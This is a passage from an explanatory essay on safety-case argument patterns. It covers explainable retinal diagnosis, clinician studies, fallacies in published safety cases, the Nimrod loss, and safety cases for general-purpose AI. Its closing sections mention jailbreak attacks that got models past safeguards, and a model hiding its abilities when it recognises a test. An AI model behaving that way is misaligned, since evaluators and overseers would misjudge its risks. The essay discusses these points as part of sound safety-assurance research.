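The context claims have much weaker support. For the claim that explanations are available in the clinical setting, the support given in the diagram is a remark that clinicians "clearly" need access to them there. This need justifies the requirement, but it isn't evidence that the system meets it.

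### Is the map faithful by definition?

Ward and Habli say the method is faithful by definition, because the interpretation of the system's logic is that logic itself. This is partly right, because the second network never receives the scan, so anything that influences the diagnosis must pass through a tissue map. If the map is badly wrong, a clinician has a good reason to reject the diagnosis. When De Fauw and colleagues first ran the system on scans from another make of scanner, the first network mistook ordinary structures for extra layers of the retina, and 46.6% of the referral suggestions were wrong. A clinician who looked at those maps could probably have seen that something was wrong.

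However, the map shows what the second network received, not why it chose a diagnosis. The second network is an ordinary neural network, and Ward and Habli acknowledge that neither network is interpreted. If the map is correct but the diagnosis is wrong, the clinician can see that the two don't match but can't tell which part of the map led to the mistake. DeepMind's *A major milestone for the treatment of eye disease* (2018) says users need "the why as well as the what", but the map mostly gives them more detail about the "what".

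*Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The system diagnosed one eye as normal, but its map marked small patches of epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of tissue that can grow over the retina. Of the 30 optometrists who saw both outputs, seven diagnosed a membrane. The network that produced the map was trained on scans in which people had marked every trace of membrane, while the network that made the diagnosis learned from diagnoses by clinicians who disregarded harmless traces. Each output was therefore consistent with its network's training, but nothing on the screen explained this.

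The map on the screen may not be what the second network received. The full system has five versions of the first network, each producing one map, and five versions of the second, each processing all five maps. It then averages the 25 results. The second networks also receive a reduced copy of each map, with about 15% as many points. De Fauw and colleagues built a viewer that lets clinicians switch between the five maps, but Carmichael and colleagues showed their optometrists an average of the five, which none of the second networks had received.

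A more defensible top claim would be that clinicians can inspect the tissue maps from which the system derives its diagnosis. For clinicians to know why the system chose that diagnosis, the team would need to add a local explanation of the second network.

### Four illustrative requirements

The table lists requirements for this system, derived from the pattern's claims in the same way as those for the stop-sign detector. These requirements are illustrations, and neither Ward and Habli nor DeepMind proposed them.

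| Label and claim | Audience | Moment | Measure and threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR1: right time | Clinician reading the scan | Before recording a decision | The screen includes the maps for 100% of the diagnoses it displays | Check the logs for 1,000 consecutive scans |
| IR2: right method (fidelity) | The same clinician | The same moment | The displayed maps, reduced to the second network's resolution, match its inputs at every point | Compare them automatically for every test scan |
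| IR3: right method (kind) | Clinician who doubts a diagnosis of disease | Within five seconds of asking | Replacing the highlighted part of the map with healthy tissue changes the diagnosis in at least 90% of cases; replacing another part of the same size does so in at most 10% | Edit the maps of 500 scans and rerun the second network |
| IR4: right format | Clinicians from the clinics that will use the system | While making a diagnosis | They reject at least 80% of the system's wrong diagnoses and accept at least 90% of its right ones | Have them read scans with known diagnoses |

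The pattern supplies the threshold for IR1, because the completed argument calls for an explanation alongside every diagnosis. It also supplies the one for IR2. If the interpretation is supposed to be the system's own logic, anything short of an exact match breaks the claim. For explanations that only approximate a model, the pattern requires them to be "suitably" faithful, so the developer has to choose figures such as the 90% and 10% in IR3. (The test for IR3 isn't perfect either, since an edited map may look unlike any real eye. Editing a second region of the same size is a partial check on this.)

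The setting and audience claims identify a place and a group of people but contain no numbers. This leaves a gap in IR1, because a system that can't process a scan displays no diagnosis and can therefore meet IR1 while giving the clinician nothing. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*, tested the Moorfields system on scans from British high-street optometrists. The system could not process 30% of the images from the two makes of scanner it supported, because of their size or format. A team should also set a minimum share of scans for which the system must produce a map, but the pattern gives no guidance on how to choose it.

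The threshold for IR4 has to come from the hazard analysis, because the pattern does not provide one. Suppose the system misdiagnoses 5 patients in 100, and the hospital can tolerate 1 in 100 leaving with the system's wrong diagnosis. Clinicians must then reject at least 80% of the wrong diagnoses. IR4 needs its second half because a clinician who rejected every diagnosis would meet the first half.

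### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

Carmichael and colleagues did roughly what IR4 calls for. Their 30 optometrists each diagnosed ten cases without AI, ten with the system's diagnosis, and ten with both the diagnosis and the map. The researchers deliberately included far more wrong and ambiguous outputs than the system normally produces. These are the shares of answers that agreed with the reference diagnosis, which an ophthalmologist had made after examining the patient:

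| Cases | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 242 of 300 (81%) | 224 of 300 (75%) | 204 of 300 (68%) |
| System right | | 199 of 210 (95%) | 174 of 210 (83%) |
| System wrong | | 25 of 90 (28%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |

With the map, the optometrists did significantly worse when the system was right and not significantly better when it was wrong, yet they reported more trust in the system. If every answer that differed from the system's counts as a rejection, they rejected 37 of its 90 wrong diagnoses (41%), about half of what IR4 requires. They accepted only 83% of its correct diagnoses, so this display would fail both halves of the requirement.

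The study doesn't show that the map would harm patients. The researchers used a different set of ten cases for each format, and although they matched the sets for diagnosis and difficulty, the match couldn't be exact. Of the 25 correct answers lost with the map, 16 came from two cases. One was the eye with traces of membrane. In the other, the map marked possible fluid in an eye with dry macular degeneration, and 11 optometrists diagnosed the wet form. Carmichael and colleagues accept that a specialist could have agreed with the optometrists in both cases. The 90 answers about wrong diagnoses also come from only three cases, so a team testing IR4 would need many more scans as well as enough clinicians.

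These results count mainly against the format claim. Clinicians could read the map, but it drew their attention to details that rightly played no part in the diagnosis. The results also suggest that the map was the wrong kind of interpretation for deciding whether to accept a diagnosis, which is part of the method claim.

The most direct recent evidence on the method claim comes from chest X-rays. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on images from one American hospital and tested them there, at a second American hospital and at two hospitals in Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the diseases the networks reported were false alarms. The researchers scored each saliency heatmap by how strongly it concentrated on the chest, then tested whether this score helped detect wrong results.

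A detector based on the network's own confidence did almost as well or better without the heatmap score. Adding the score never raised the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by more than 0.011. In Vietnam, 57% of one network's reported diseases were false alarms. Keeping the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps lowered it only to 50%. When the researchers refitted the detector using correct labels from each new hospital, the heatmaps helped somewhat to find missed diseases at some sites, but they still didn't help to find false alarms.

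Low fidelity doesn't seem to explain this failure. The heatmaps changed completely when the researchers randomised the network's final layer, so they did depend on what the network had learned. Chapagai and colleagues point out that, for one common type of network, a class activation map (a standard form of heatmap) is an exact rearrangement of the score behind the decision. Such a map is strictly faithful, but it can't give independent evidence that the decision is wrong. A team could therefore support the fidelity half of the method claim with an explanation that doesn't help catch errors. The study had no human readers, though, and a radiologist might notice something in a heatmap that a single score doesn't show.

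*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) compares explanation formats using a survey of 33 physicians. The physicians preferred a box around the finding combined with a written report, and rated this combination best for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. But across all the formats, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. High ratings are reasonable evidence that an audience can understand a format, but very weak evidence that it will help them catch errors. Some studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) measure whether users think explanations would make them more accurate, and others measure users' accuracy with and without support. Only the second kind of measure could serve as a test for IR4.

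Some studies are more encouraging. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a review from August 2026, describes a retinal model designed to be interpretable from the start. Highlighting the regions with the strongest evidence made readers faster and more accurate on difficult cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review from June 2026, cites an experiment that measured nearly the same thing as IR4. Clinicians given explanations were better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. The review also lists this experiment among three that found problems such as over-reliance, so some users may still trust the system too much even when average performance improves.

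The audience matters too. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) studied people without medical training who read radiology reports. Some participants who would have been wrong on their own reached the right answer after seeing an explanation of a wrong AI prediction, apparently because the explanation made them reconsider. A specialist might react differently, so this result supports the audience claim only for lay readers.

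*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found that the most consistent influences on clinicians were whether the AI was correct and what they already thought of AI. Explainability was among the factors that researchers had often studied, but its effects were less consistent. For a hospital, making the system wrong less often may therefore be a safer way to reduce harm than relying on explanations to expose its errors. The Moorfields system has room for improvement here. In the high-street trial it recognised 96.4% of the patients who needed a referral, but only 20% of those who didn't. (The experts who set the standard also had the patients' histories, which the system did not.)

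### Evaluating the pattern itself

Ward and Habli left evaluation to future work, in which they wanted to present the pattern to machine-learning practitioners and improve it with their feedback. The studies of clinicians test particular explanations, so their results can support or undermine claims in a completed argument, but they don't show whether the pattern helps a team write a better argument. A later paper that Habli co-wrote, *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), places explainability methods within a safety argument and concludes that they are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety.

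Researchers could evaluate the pattern by giving two groups of developers the same system, giving only one group the pattern, and comparing the requirements they write. For the retinal system, it would be a useful result if more developers with the pattern than without it asked what clinicians should do when the map and the diagnosis disagree. The 2020 example doesn't raise that question, although the people who wrote it also designed the pattern.

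## When the support a pattern gives carries over to a new system

A team that uses an argument pattern hopes to inherit some of the confidence that similar arguments have earned elsewhere. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous, and they recommend explicit patterns as a way to reduce the danger. Whether a pattern justifies any confidence in a new system depends on five premises:

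- The arguments that the pattern came from were sound.
- The pattern keeps what made them sound.
- The new setting matches the one that the pattern assumes.
- The team fills in the blanks truthfully.
- Reviewers can see what is missing.

All five have to hold. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 59% sure that all five do (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

### Fallacies in real safety cases

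*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports a search for faulty reasoning in published safety cases. The team found eight cases and chose three that non-experts could follow. Two researchers read each case separately, then agreed on which of their objections were justified.

| Safety case | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Agreed total |
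|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical gaps between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic management for the whole of European airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 |

In the first case, 16 of the 29 fallacies involved reasons that did not support the claim, and 15 of those were instances of the same inference. For example, one claim is that there is enough direct evidence that the training for flight crews is validly designed. Three of the four reasons given for it establish only that somebody has specified some aspect of the training, and a course can be specified in great detail and still be badly designed.

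The total of 29 therefore overstates the number of separate mistakes. But a pattern can multiply a mistake in the same way. If the faulty step is on a branch that repeats for every hazard, the argument for a system with fifteen hazards will contain that step fifteen times.

The reviewers agreed on only 4 of those 29 fallacies, partly because one of them stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times. But each reviewer also found two ambiguous passages, and they weren't the same two. A past review that accepted an argument is therefore fairly weak evidence that the argument was sound.

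Three cases are a small sample, and two of them were preliminary. Greenwell and colleagues also judged only the reasoning, so they did not show that any of the systems was unsafe.

A pattern's author can fix an argument before anyone reuses it. The safety case for all of European airspace didn't cover controllers handing over aircraft to colleagues in the next region. Kelly and McDermid's functional decomposition pattern includes a claim about interactions between the parts of a system, so a team that adapted it to regions would have had to address these handovers.

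However, the repaired argument has no track record of its own, so confidence in it has to come from the author's reasoning and from trials of the pattern. For machine learning, there is not much else to rely on. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) reports that industry has no consensus on which methods are sufficient to evaluate a learned function where safety is critical. Paterson and colleagues describe a pattern only as good practice that is "believed to be applicable" more generally.

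### What a pattern leaves out

Both reviewers found the Swiss waste-store case the most convincing of the three. Several separate lines of argument support its claim that a clay formation is stable enough to keep the store safe for at least ten million years. A panel of experts decided which uncertain scenarios to analyse.

Suppose someone turned this last step into a pattern with the claim "{Experts} have considered {scenarios}". The wording would fit any project, even one whose experts knew much less about the relevant hazards, but the original claim was strong because of what those particular experts knew about the clay.

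Abstraction can also improve an argument. One of the two fallacies in the Swiss case was that it did not mention which scenarios the panel had rejected, or why. An author who noticed this could add {rejected scenarios} to the pattern, so that later teams would have to list them.

The reasons for each step are probably the easiest part of a pattern to lose when a team copies only an outline. Adelard's templates give these reasons in side claims, which Bloomfield and colleagues often leave out of their outlines for brevity. They warn that a real application would need to detail and justify them.

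Good documentation of a pattern can preserve the reasons the original argument was convincing, along with the known pitfalls. But many of the patterns that Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz collected came with only a structure, so a user cannot tell what those reasons were.

### Matching the setting on paper and in practice

Two settings with the same written procedures can differ in practice. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025; BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded") gives an example from intensive care. Under the standard procedure, a nurse must have a written prescription before giving a drug through a drip. In an emergency, or when the doctor is too busy, the nurse may give the drug first on the understanding that the doctor will write the prescription later.

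Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that will not release a drug without an electronic prescription. A safety argument that assumes staff follow the standard procedure will seem to fit the hospital, but the system could delay treatment when speed matters most. The team would have to study what the nurses actually do.

The numbers in a requirement can also depend on unstated facts about the setting. One requirement for the satellite wildfire alert system limits false alerts to the rate of an existing service, which averages 52 a month. Another team might copy the 52 for an area one tenth the size. If false alerts are proportional to area, that team would be accepting ten times as many per square kilometre.

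Evidence about which model is best may not carry over either. Habli and colleagues describe tests of image classifiers in which the most accurate model changed as the researchers added haze. A developer who chose a model using clear images, and justified the choice well, could still have the wrong model for a hazy place.

The original and new settings need to match only in the respects that the argument depends on, since no pattern could be reused if they had to be identical. A pattern makes the match easier to check by listing those respects as contexts and assumptions, though the list covers only what the pattern's author thought of.

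The check is most reliable when the function is simple and the team knows its environment well. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* cites an earlier project that built a convincing argument for a simple learned function from properties of the model and environment that were known with high certainty. It contrasts this with a "semantic gap", the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. The gap widens as the environment becomes less predictable and as people hand more decisions to the system. A car in city traffic has a much wider gap than a machine in a closed factory, even if their safety cases use the same pattern.

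### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser (extracts in *The Nimrod Review*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000 (*Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books).

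Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review of the loss of Nimrod XV230, found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became essentially a paperwork exercise.

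MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* presents the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But in the same passage quoted by Aerossurance, Haddon-Cave concludes that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. He seems to have been condemning how this safety case was prepared, not the whole method. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his advice that safety cases should be about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

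A pattern could make this failure more likely, because it makes it easier to produce a document that looks finished. A team that already believes its system is safe could fill each blank by citing a real report, without investigating anything new.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases for this bias. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) attributes the criticism to Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). The criticism applies fairly strongly to patterns, because a pattern's top claim usually states that the system is safe before the team has collected any evidence. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*,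 writes that research has shown that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (Ladkin, 2014), part of a mailing-list exchange with Leveson, cites a study which found that confirmation bias played no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. This is reassuring about reviewers, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the people who write safety cases. If a team runs tests in rain and fog but includes only the rain results in the safety case, the argument may contain no fallacy for a reviewer to detect.

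Another message in the *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* discussion defends safety cases better. Its writer knew of companies that had presented the same material for the same equipment both to civil aviation certifiers and under a safety-case regime, and saw no systematic bias in how the assessors worked. If this is typical, switching to another form of certification would not remove the problem.

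Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases* (2021), accept confirmation bias as a credible criticism of safety cases, although all three work on them at York. The obvious remedy is to make somebody responsible for finding evidence against the claims early enough that the results can still change the design. An adviser who is independent in name only will not be enough, since the Nimrod project had one throughout.

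### York's two case studies

The best evidence that patterns help people see what is missing comes from the two case studies that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2011. The patterns had to be flexible and focus on how software contributes to hazards. They also had to be easy for development teams to understand and apply, and produce arguments whose sufficiency was easy to judge.

The first study concerned the Wildcat, a driverless off-road vehicle built by BAE Systems. It navigates by GPS, and when it loses the signal it relies on motion sensors, whose estimate of its position drifts. The researchers who wrote the argument had never used the patterns and had little experience of safety cases. They took one hazard, a collision after the signal is lost, and developed the argument to the point where evidence would be needed.

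They first had to state how the software could contribute to the hazard, and found that nobody had done so. The existing requirement was that the vehicle keep to its last good path until the signal returned, but software, hardware or both could meet it. They therefore specified the software failure, which was not planning a safe path without the signal, and derived software requirements from it.

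One of those requirements is that the software stop the vehicle if the signal is lost for more than 30 seconds. This is hard to reconcile with the original requirement, under which a vehicle that spends a minute in a tunnel should keep going. The patterns include a claim that the requirements at each level are appropriate and traceable to the level above, but Hawkins and colleagues do not discuss the conflict. Including the right claim in the diagram does not guarantee that anyone will examine it properly.

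The second study was of safety-critical avionics software at an early stage of development. One component, the controller, did all the work. Another, the safety monitor, checked each critical output and blocked any that would violate a defined safety property. The patterns called for direct evidence, at every level of the design, that the software satisfied those properties:

| Level of design | Evidence | What the evidence is checked against |
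|---|---|---|
| Whole software system | System tests | The safety properties |
| Safety monitor module | Module tests | The module's own specification |
| Classes within the module | Unit tests | The class design |
| Source code | Static analysis | Annotations in the code that state what to prove |

The problem was in the lower rows. A class could pass all its unit tests and still let through a dangerous command if its designer had misunderstood a safety property. The static analysis likewise gave little assurance unless the annotations expressed the properties correctly. The patterns also showed that the developers had looked for new hazardous failures in the software's architecture but not at the other levels. The developers said they had given much of their attention to general good practice rather than to specific ways the software could contribute to a hazard.

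Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the patterns met all four criteria. The evidence that the patterns exposed gaps is good, because the paper identifies those gaps. The evidence for ease of use is weaker. They report some confusion at the start of the Wildcat study and difficulties for unfamiliar users in general, yet conclude that newcomers applied the patterns with relative ease. Those newcomers were also researchers, not an industrial development team. The case studies showed that the patterns needed improvements, including clearer instructions for instantiating them.

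Neither study had a comparison group. Without the patterns, the developers might have found the same gaps in an ordinary review or, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest, found them later at greater cost. Nobody counted the gaps that the patterns did not reveal, which could include hazards with no claim in the diagram.

When an argument follows an accepted pattern, Greenwell and colleagues recommend that the reviewer check that the team has instantiated the pattern properly and has not omitted evidence. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, describes manual reviews as labour-intensive and dependent on expensive expertise. A company under pressure may therefore be tempted to review an argument less because its structure is familiar.

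### Do assurance cases work?

York's studies are unusual mainly because they were done and published. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report that there is very little published work on reusing patterns, particularly between organisations. Companies may have useful experience of their own, but nobody outside them can learn from it or check it.

The evidence for assurance cases in general isn't much better. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses in a range of industries. In a second report for NASA, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), they identified seven claims that people make for the method, including that it is more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and organises information better. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that this report relied entirely on published literature and interviews, and that very little of the literature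 was systematic empirical work. Engineers who say that a method helped them may be right, but they can't know what would have happened without it.

Accident rates are also hard to interpret. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Drilling for oil at sea would be dangerous under any regulations, so comparing it with another industry reveals little about safety cases. Comparing similar oil platforms under different regulations would be more informative.

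The alternatives to safety cases also lack evidence. Graydon and Holloway note in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "work" means here. The lack of evidence for safety cases is therefore not, by itself, a reason to replace them with detailed standards.

Graydon later proposed testable hypotheses that one kind of argument gives a given person more of some benefit than an alternative does. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins object that these hypotheses leave out the type of system and the circumstances. A pattern might be very useful to a small company building its first medical device and add almost nothing for an experienced aircraft manufacturer. Habli and his colleagues also want theories of how safety cases help, since a company is unlikely to pay to develop the same system twice just to compare the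 results.

Experiments on reviewing would be much cheaper. Greenwell and colleagues planned to give students and engineers safety arguments with fallacies inserted at random, and to compare those who had a list of fallacies with those who did not. A similar experiment could directly test whether patterns help reviewers notice missing evidence. Researchers would remove some of the evidence from a safety case and compare reviewers who had the pattern with those who did not. The results would not establish that patterns make systems safer.

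### Writing doubts into the argument

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater, or reason for doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it.

Suppose a team claims that its detector finds at least 95% of stop signs, citing a test in which it found 97%. A second, larger test in which it found 91% would be a rebutting defeater. The discovery that the developers had trained the detector on the test images would be an undercutting defeater. The detector might still find at least 95% of signs on the road, but the first test would no longer be a good reason to think so.

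Adelard's templates use a method called Assurance 2.0, which combines defeaters with limits on the form of the argument. Each step must be one of five kinds:

| Kind of step | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing |
| Concretion | Makes a vague term precise |
| Calculation or proof | Computes or proves a value |
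| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim directly to evidence |

These limits are meant to prevent some errors of reasoning. For instance, a team that tests a detector on a workstation and then makes a claim about the detector in the car is using substitution, so it has to justify treating the two as equivalent. Defeaters deal more with mistaken beliefs about how the system and its surroundings behave.

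A team starts with an outline of the argument, attaches the doubts it can think of, called defeaters, and then adds claims and evidence to answer them. Typical defeaters are that the analysis missed some hazards, that the tests covered too little, or that personal bias affected the case. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, because the writer of a counter-case succeeds by finding problems. Adelard held two workshops on defeaters with outside experts from the United States and Germany.

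In principle, the team could also calculate how much confidence remains after accounting for the doubts, but Bloomfield and colleagues call the method for doing so "very much a research topic". Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and found that every one could produce implausible results, according to slides by Rushby (2017). They also write in their report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, that the proposals' supporters usually offer an illustrative example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment.

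Most teams will therefore have to judge whether they have reduced each doubt enough for it not to matter. This is sensible but easy to abuse, because a team can raise a serious doubt, answer it with a weak report, declare the doubt insignificant, and remain as confident as before.

### When a list of doubts becomes routine

Several standard lists of doubts are now available. Greenwell and colleagues list 33 fallacies in eight groups. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies defeaters. Adelard's report has tables of defeaters for its templates, and the table for the requirements template also includes possible solutions.

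Such lists are useful because people keep making the same mistakes. But a team could treat one as a paperwork exercise, as happened with the Nimrod safety case, and write "see test report" beside "insufficient test coverage" without checking whether the report resolves the problem. A list that includes solutions makes this even easier.

Checking a safety case against a list of fallacies will also miss beliefs that nobody writes down. Greenwell and colleagues left wishful thinking out of their taxonomy because it was very unlikely to appear explicitly in a safety argument, and they were probably right about that. Yet the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" was very close to wishful thinking, and according to Haddon-Cave it fatally undermined the whole safety case process. A reviewer could check every sentence of a safety case against the 33 fallacies and still not discover that the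 people who wrote it had never seriously considered that the aircraft might be dangerous.

A standard list of doubts works better as a minimum than as the whole exercise. The team could also ask people from outside the project to add doubts specific to the system, such as "fuel could leak onto this hot pipe". For each doubt, it could record who investigated it, what result would have confirmed it, and what changed because of it. If a team has answered 40 doubts without changing the design, the tests or the operating limits, either the system was already excellent or the team didn't look very hard. A manager could find out which by inserting a known error and seeing whether anyone catches it.

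### General-purpose models and the BIG argument

The premise that settings match is hardest to defend for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. AMLAS assumes a defined environment and is not meant primarily for these models. A stop-sign detector has one function, and its developers can describe the roads where it will operate. A language model might be used both to summarise a patient's notes and to write control software, and its developer can't list the hazards of uses that nobody has thought of yet.

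The BIG argument by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues addresses this by splitting the safety case into linked modules:

| Module | What the team argues |
|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed |
| System | The whole system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, both within and outside its intended operating conditions |
| Purpose-specific model | The model satisfies the safety requirements for one job, using the AMLAS patterns |
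| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes |

Suppose a hospital builds a medication assistant on a language model. In the system module, its team would argue about hazards on the ward, such as a wrong dose that a tired nurse doesn't question. In the purpose-specific module, the team would show how well the adapted model performs on medication questions. An optional link connects this module to the general-purpose module, which would contain the argument about the underlying model, whatever its application. The hospital might be able to reuse the general-purpose module from the developer, but it would have to supply the other two modules and the link itself.

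This division is sensible because it limits what anyone has to claim without knowing the setting. Habli and colleagues recommend that developers not label a general capability as safe or unsafe. Developers should establish with high confidence that the model doesn't exhibit behaviours that are worrying in any setting, such as hiding abilities during testing. Safety is then assessed after someone has decided where the model will be used.

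The top claim of the general-purpose module doesn't quite follow this advice, because outcomes depend on the setting. Habli and colleagues make the same point about biological weapons. A model that explains how to make one causes no harm unless somebody wants to use the information and has the necessary resources. To support a claim about "unacceptable outcomes", the developer therefore has to make assumptions about who will use the model and what resources they have. The pattern already requires a definition of unacceptable outcomes. Adding a similar context for users and their resources would make those assumptions easier to challenge.

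Habli and colleagues did not test the complete argument on a general-purpose model. Most of their examples are systems with a specific job, such as detecting wildfires. For the general-purpose module, they cite tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by British and American government institutes, in which "jailbreak" attacks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) could make the model assist with harmful requests. That result is a rebutting defeater for any claim that the safeguards alone are sufficient. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that research on patterns for general-purpose models is at an early stage and has not yet been independently scrutinized.

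### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

One branch of the general-purpose module is an inability argument, the claim that a model isn't capable enough to cause a certain kind of harm. In 2024, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The developer first describes ways a model could help an attacker, then chooses proxy tasks to represent them, specifies how to run the tests, and connects the results to the claim about risk.

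The template replaces the usual description of a setting with a set of threats. This makes it possible to write checkable requirements for a model with no fixed job, but the parts of a requirement change:

| Part of the requirement | Stop-sign detector | Inability to carry out cyberattacks (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of frames in which it reports the sign | Share of break-in tasks it completes |
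| Threshold | At least 95% | At most 1 task in 50 |
| Conditions | Weather, light and distance | Tools, instructions, extra training, time and number of attempts |
| Method of test | Count detections in labelled frames | Run unpublished tasks on isolated computers and check whether the break-in succeeded |

An inability requirement also reverses the aim of the test, because the model passes by failing at the task, whereas a detector passes by succeeding. A careless tester can make a detector look too good by choosing easy images, and can make the model look too safe by giving it poor instructions or the wrong tools. The team therefore has to show that it made a serious effort to get the model to succeed. Habli and colleagues cite a report from the Institute that lists this among the unsolved technical problems.

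The chance that a model completes a task depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. Suppose it succeeds in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail. An attacker who can try 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). The requirement "at most 1 task in 50" can't be checked until it specifies how many attempts the model gets at each task.

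Validating such a requirement is even harder than testing it. A model might satisfy the requirement by completing none of the 50 break-in tasks, yet still pose a serious threat because it can write emails persuasive enough to trick employees into revealing their passwords. The template reduces this problem by covering several kinds of attack, each with its own tasks, but a developer still has to argue that it covers enough of them. The developer also has to justify the threshold. Deriving "1 in 50" from a tolerable number of cyberattacks requires estimating how many people would misuse the model and how much it would help them.

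A model may also score low because it recognises the test and hides its ability to complete the tasks. This possibility is an undercutting defeater for every result in the safety case, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not remove it.

A developer can reuse the structure of an inability argument for a new model but has to repeat the tests, because the new model may complete tasks that the old one failed. The developer also has to repeat them when an existing model gets better tools or more training, which may have the same effect. If the model completes the tasks, the inability argument no longer holds, and the developer needs a different one, based on safeguards.

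Some developers have adopted safety cases, at least in part. According to Habli and colleagues, by 2025 Anthropic had published preliminary safety cases and was using them to support its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind considered using safety cases during development and before and after deployment to assess whether measures against misuse were sufficient. Two developers can both use safety cases and still not share a pattern. Without common definitions, tasks and thresholds, an outside reviewer would find it hard to compare one company's claim that a model is safe enough with another's.
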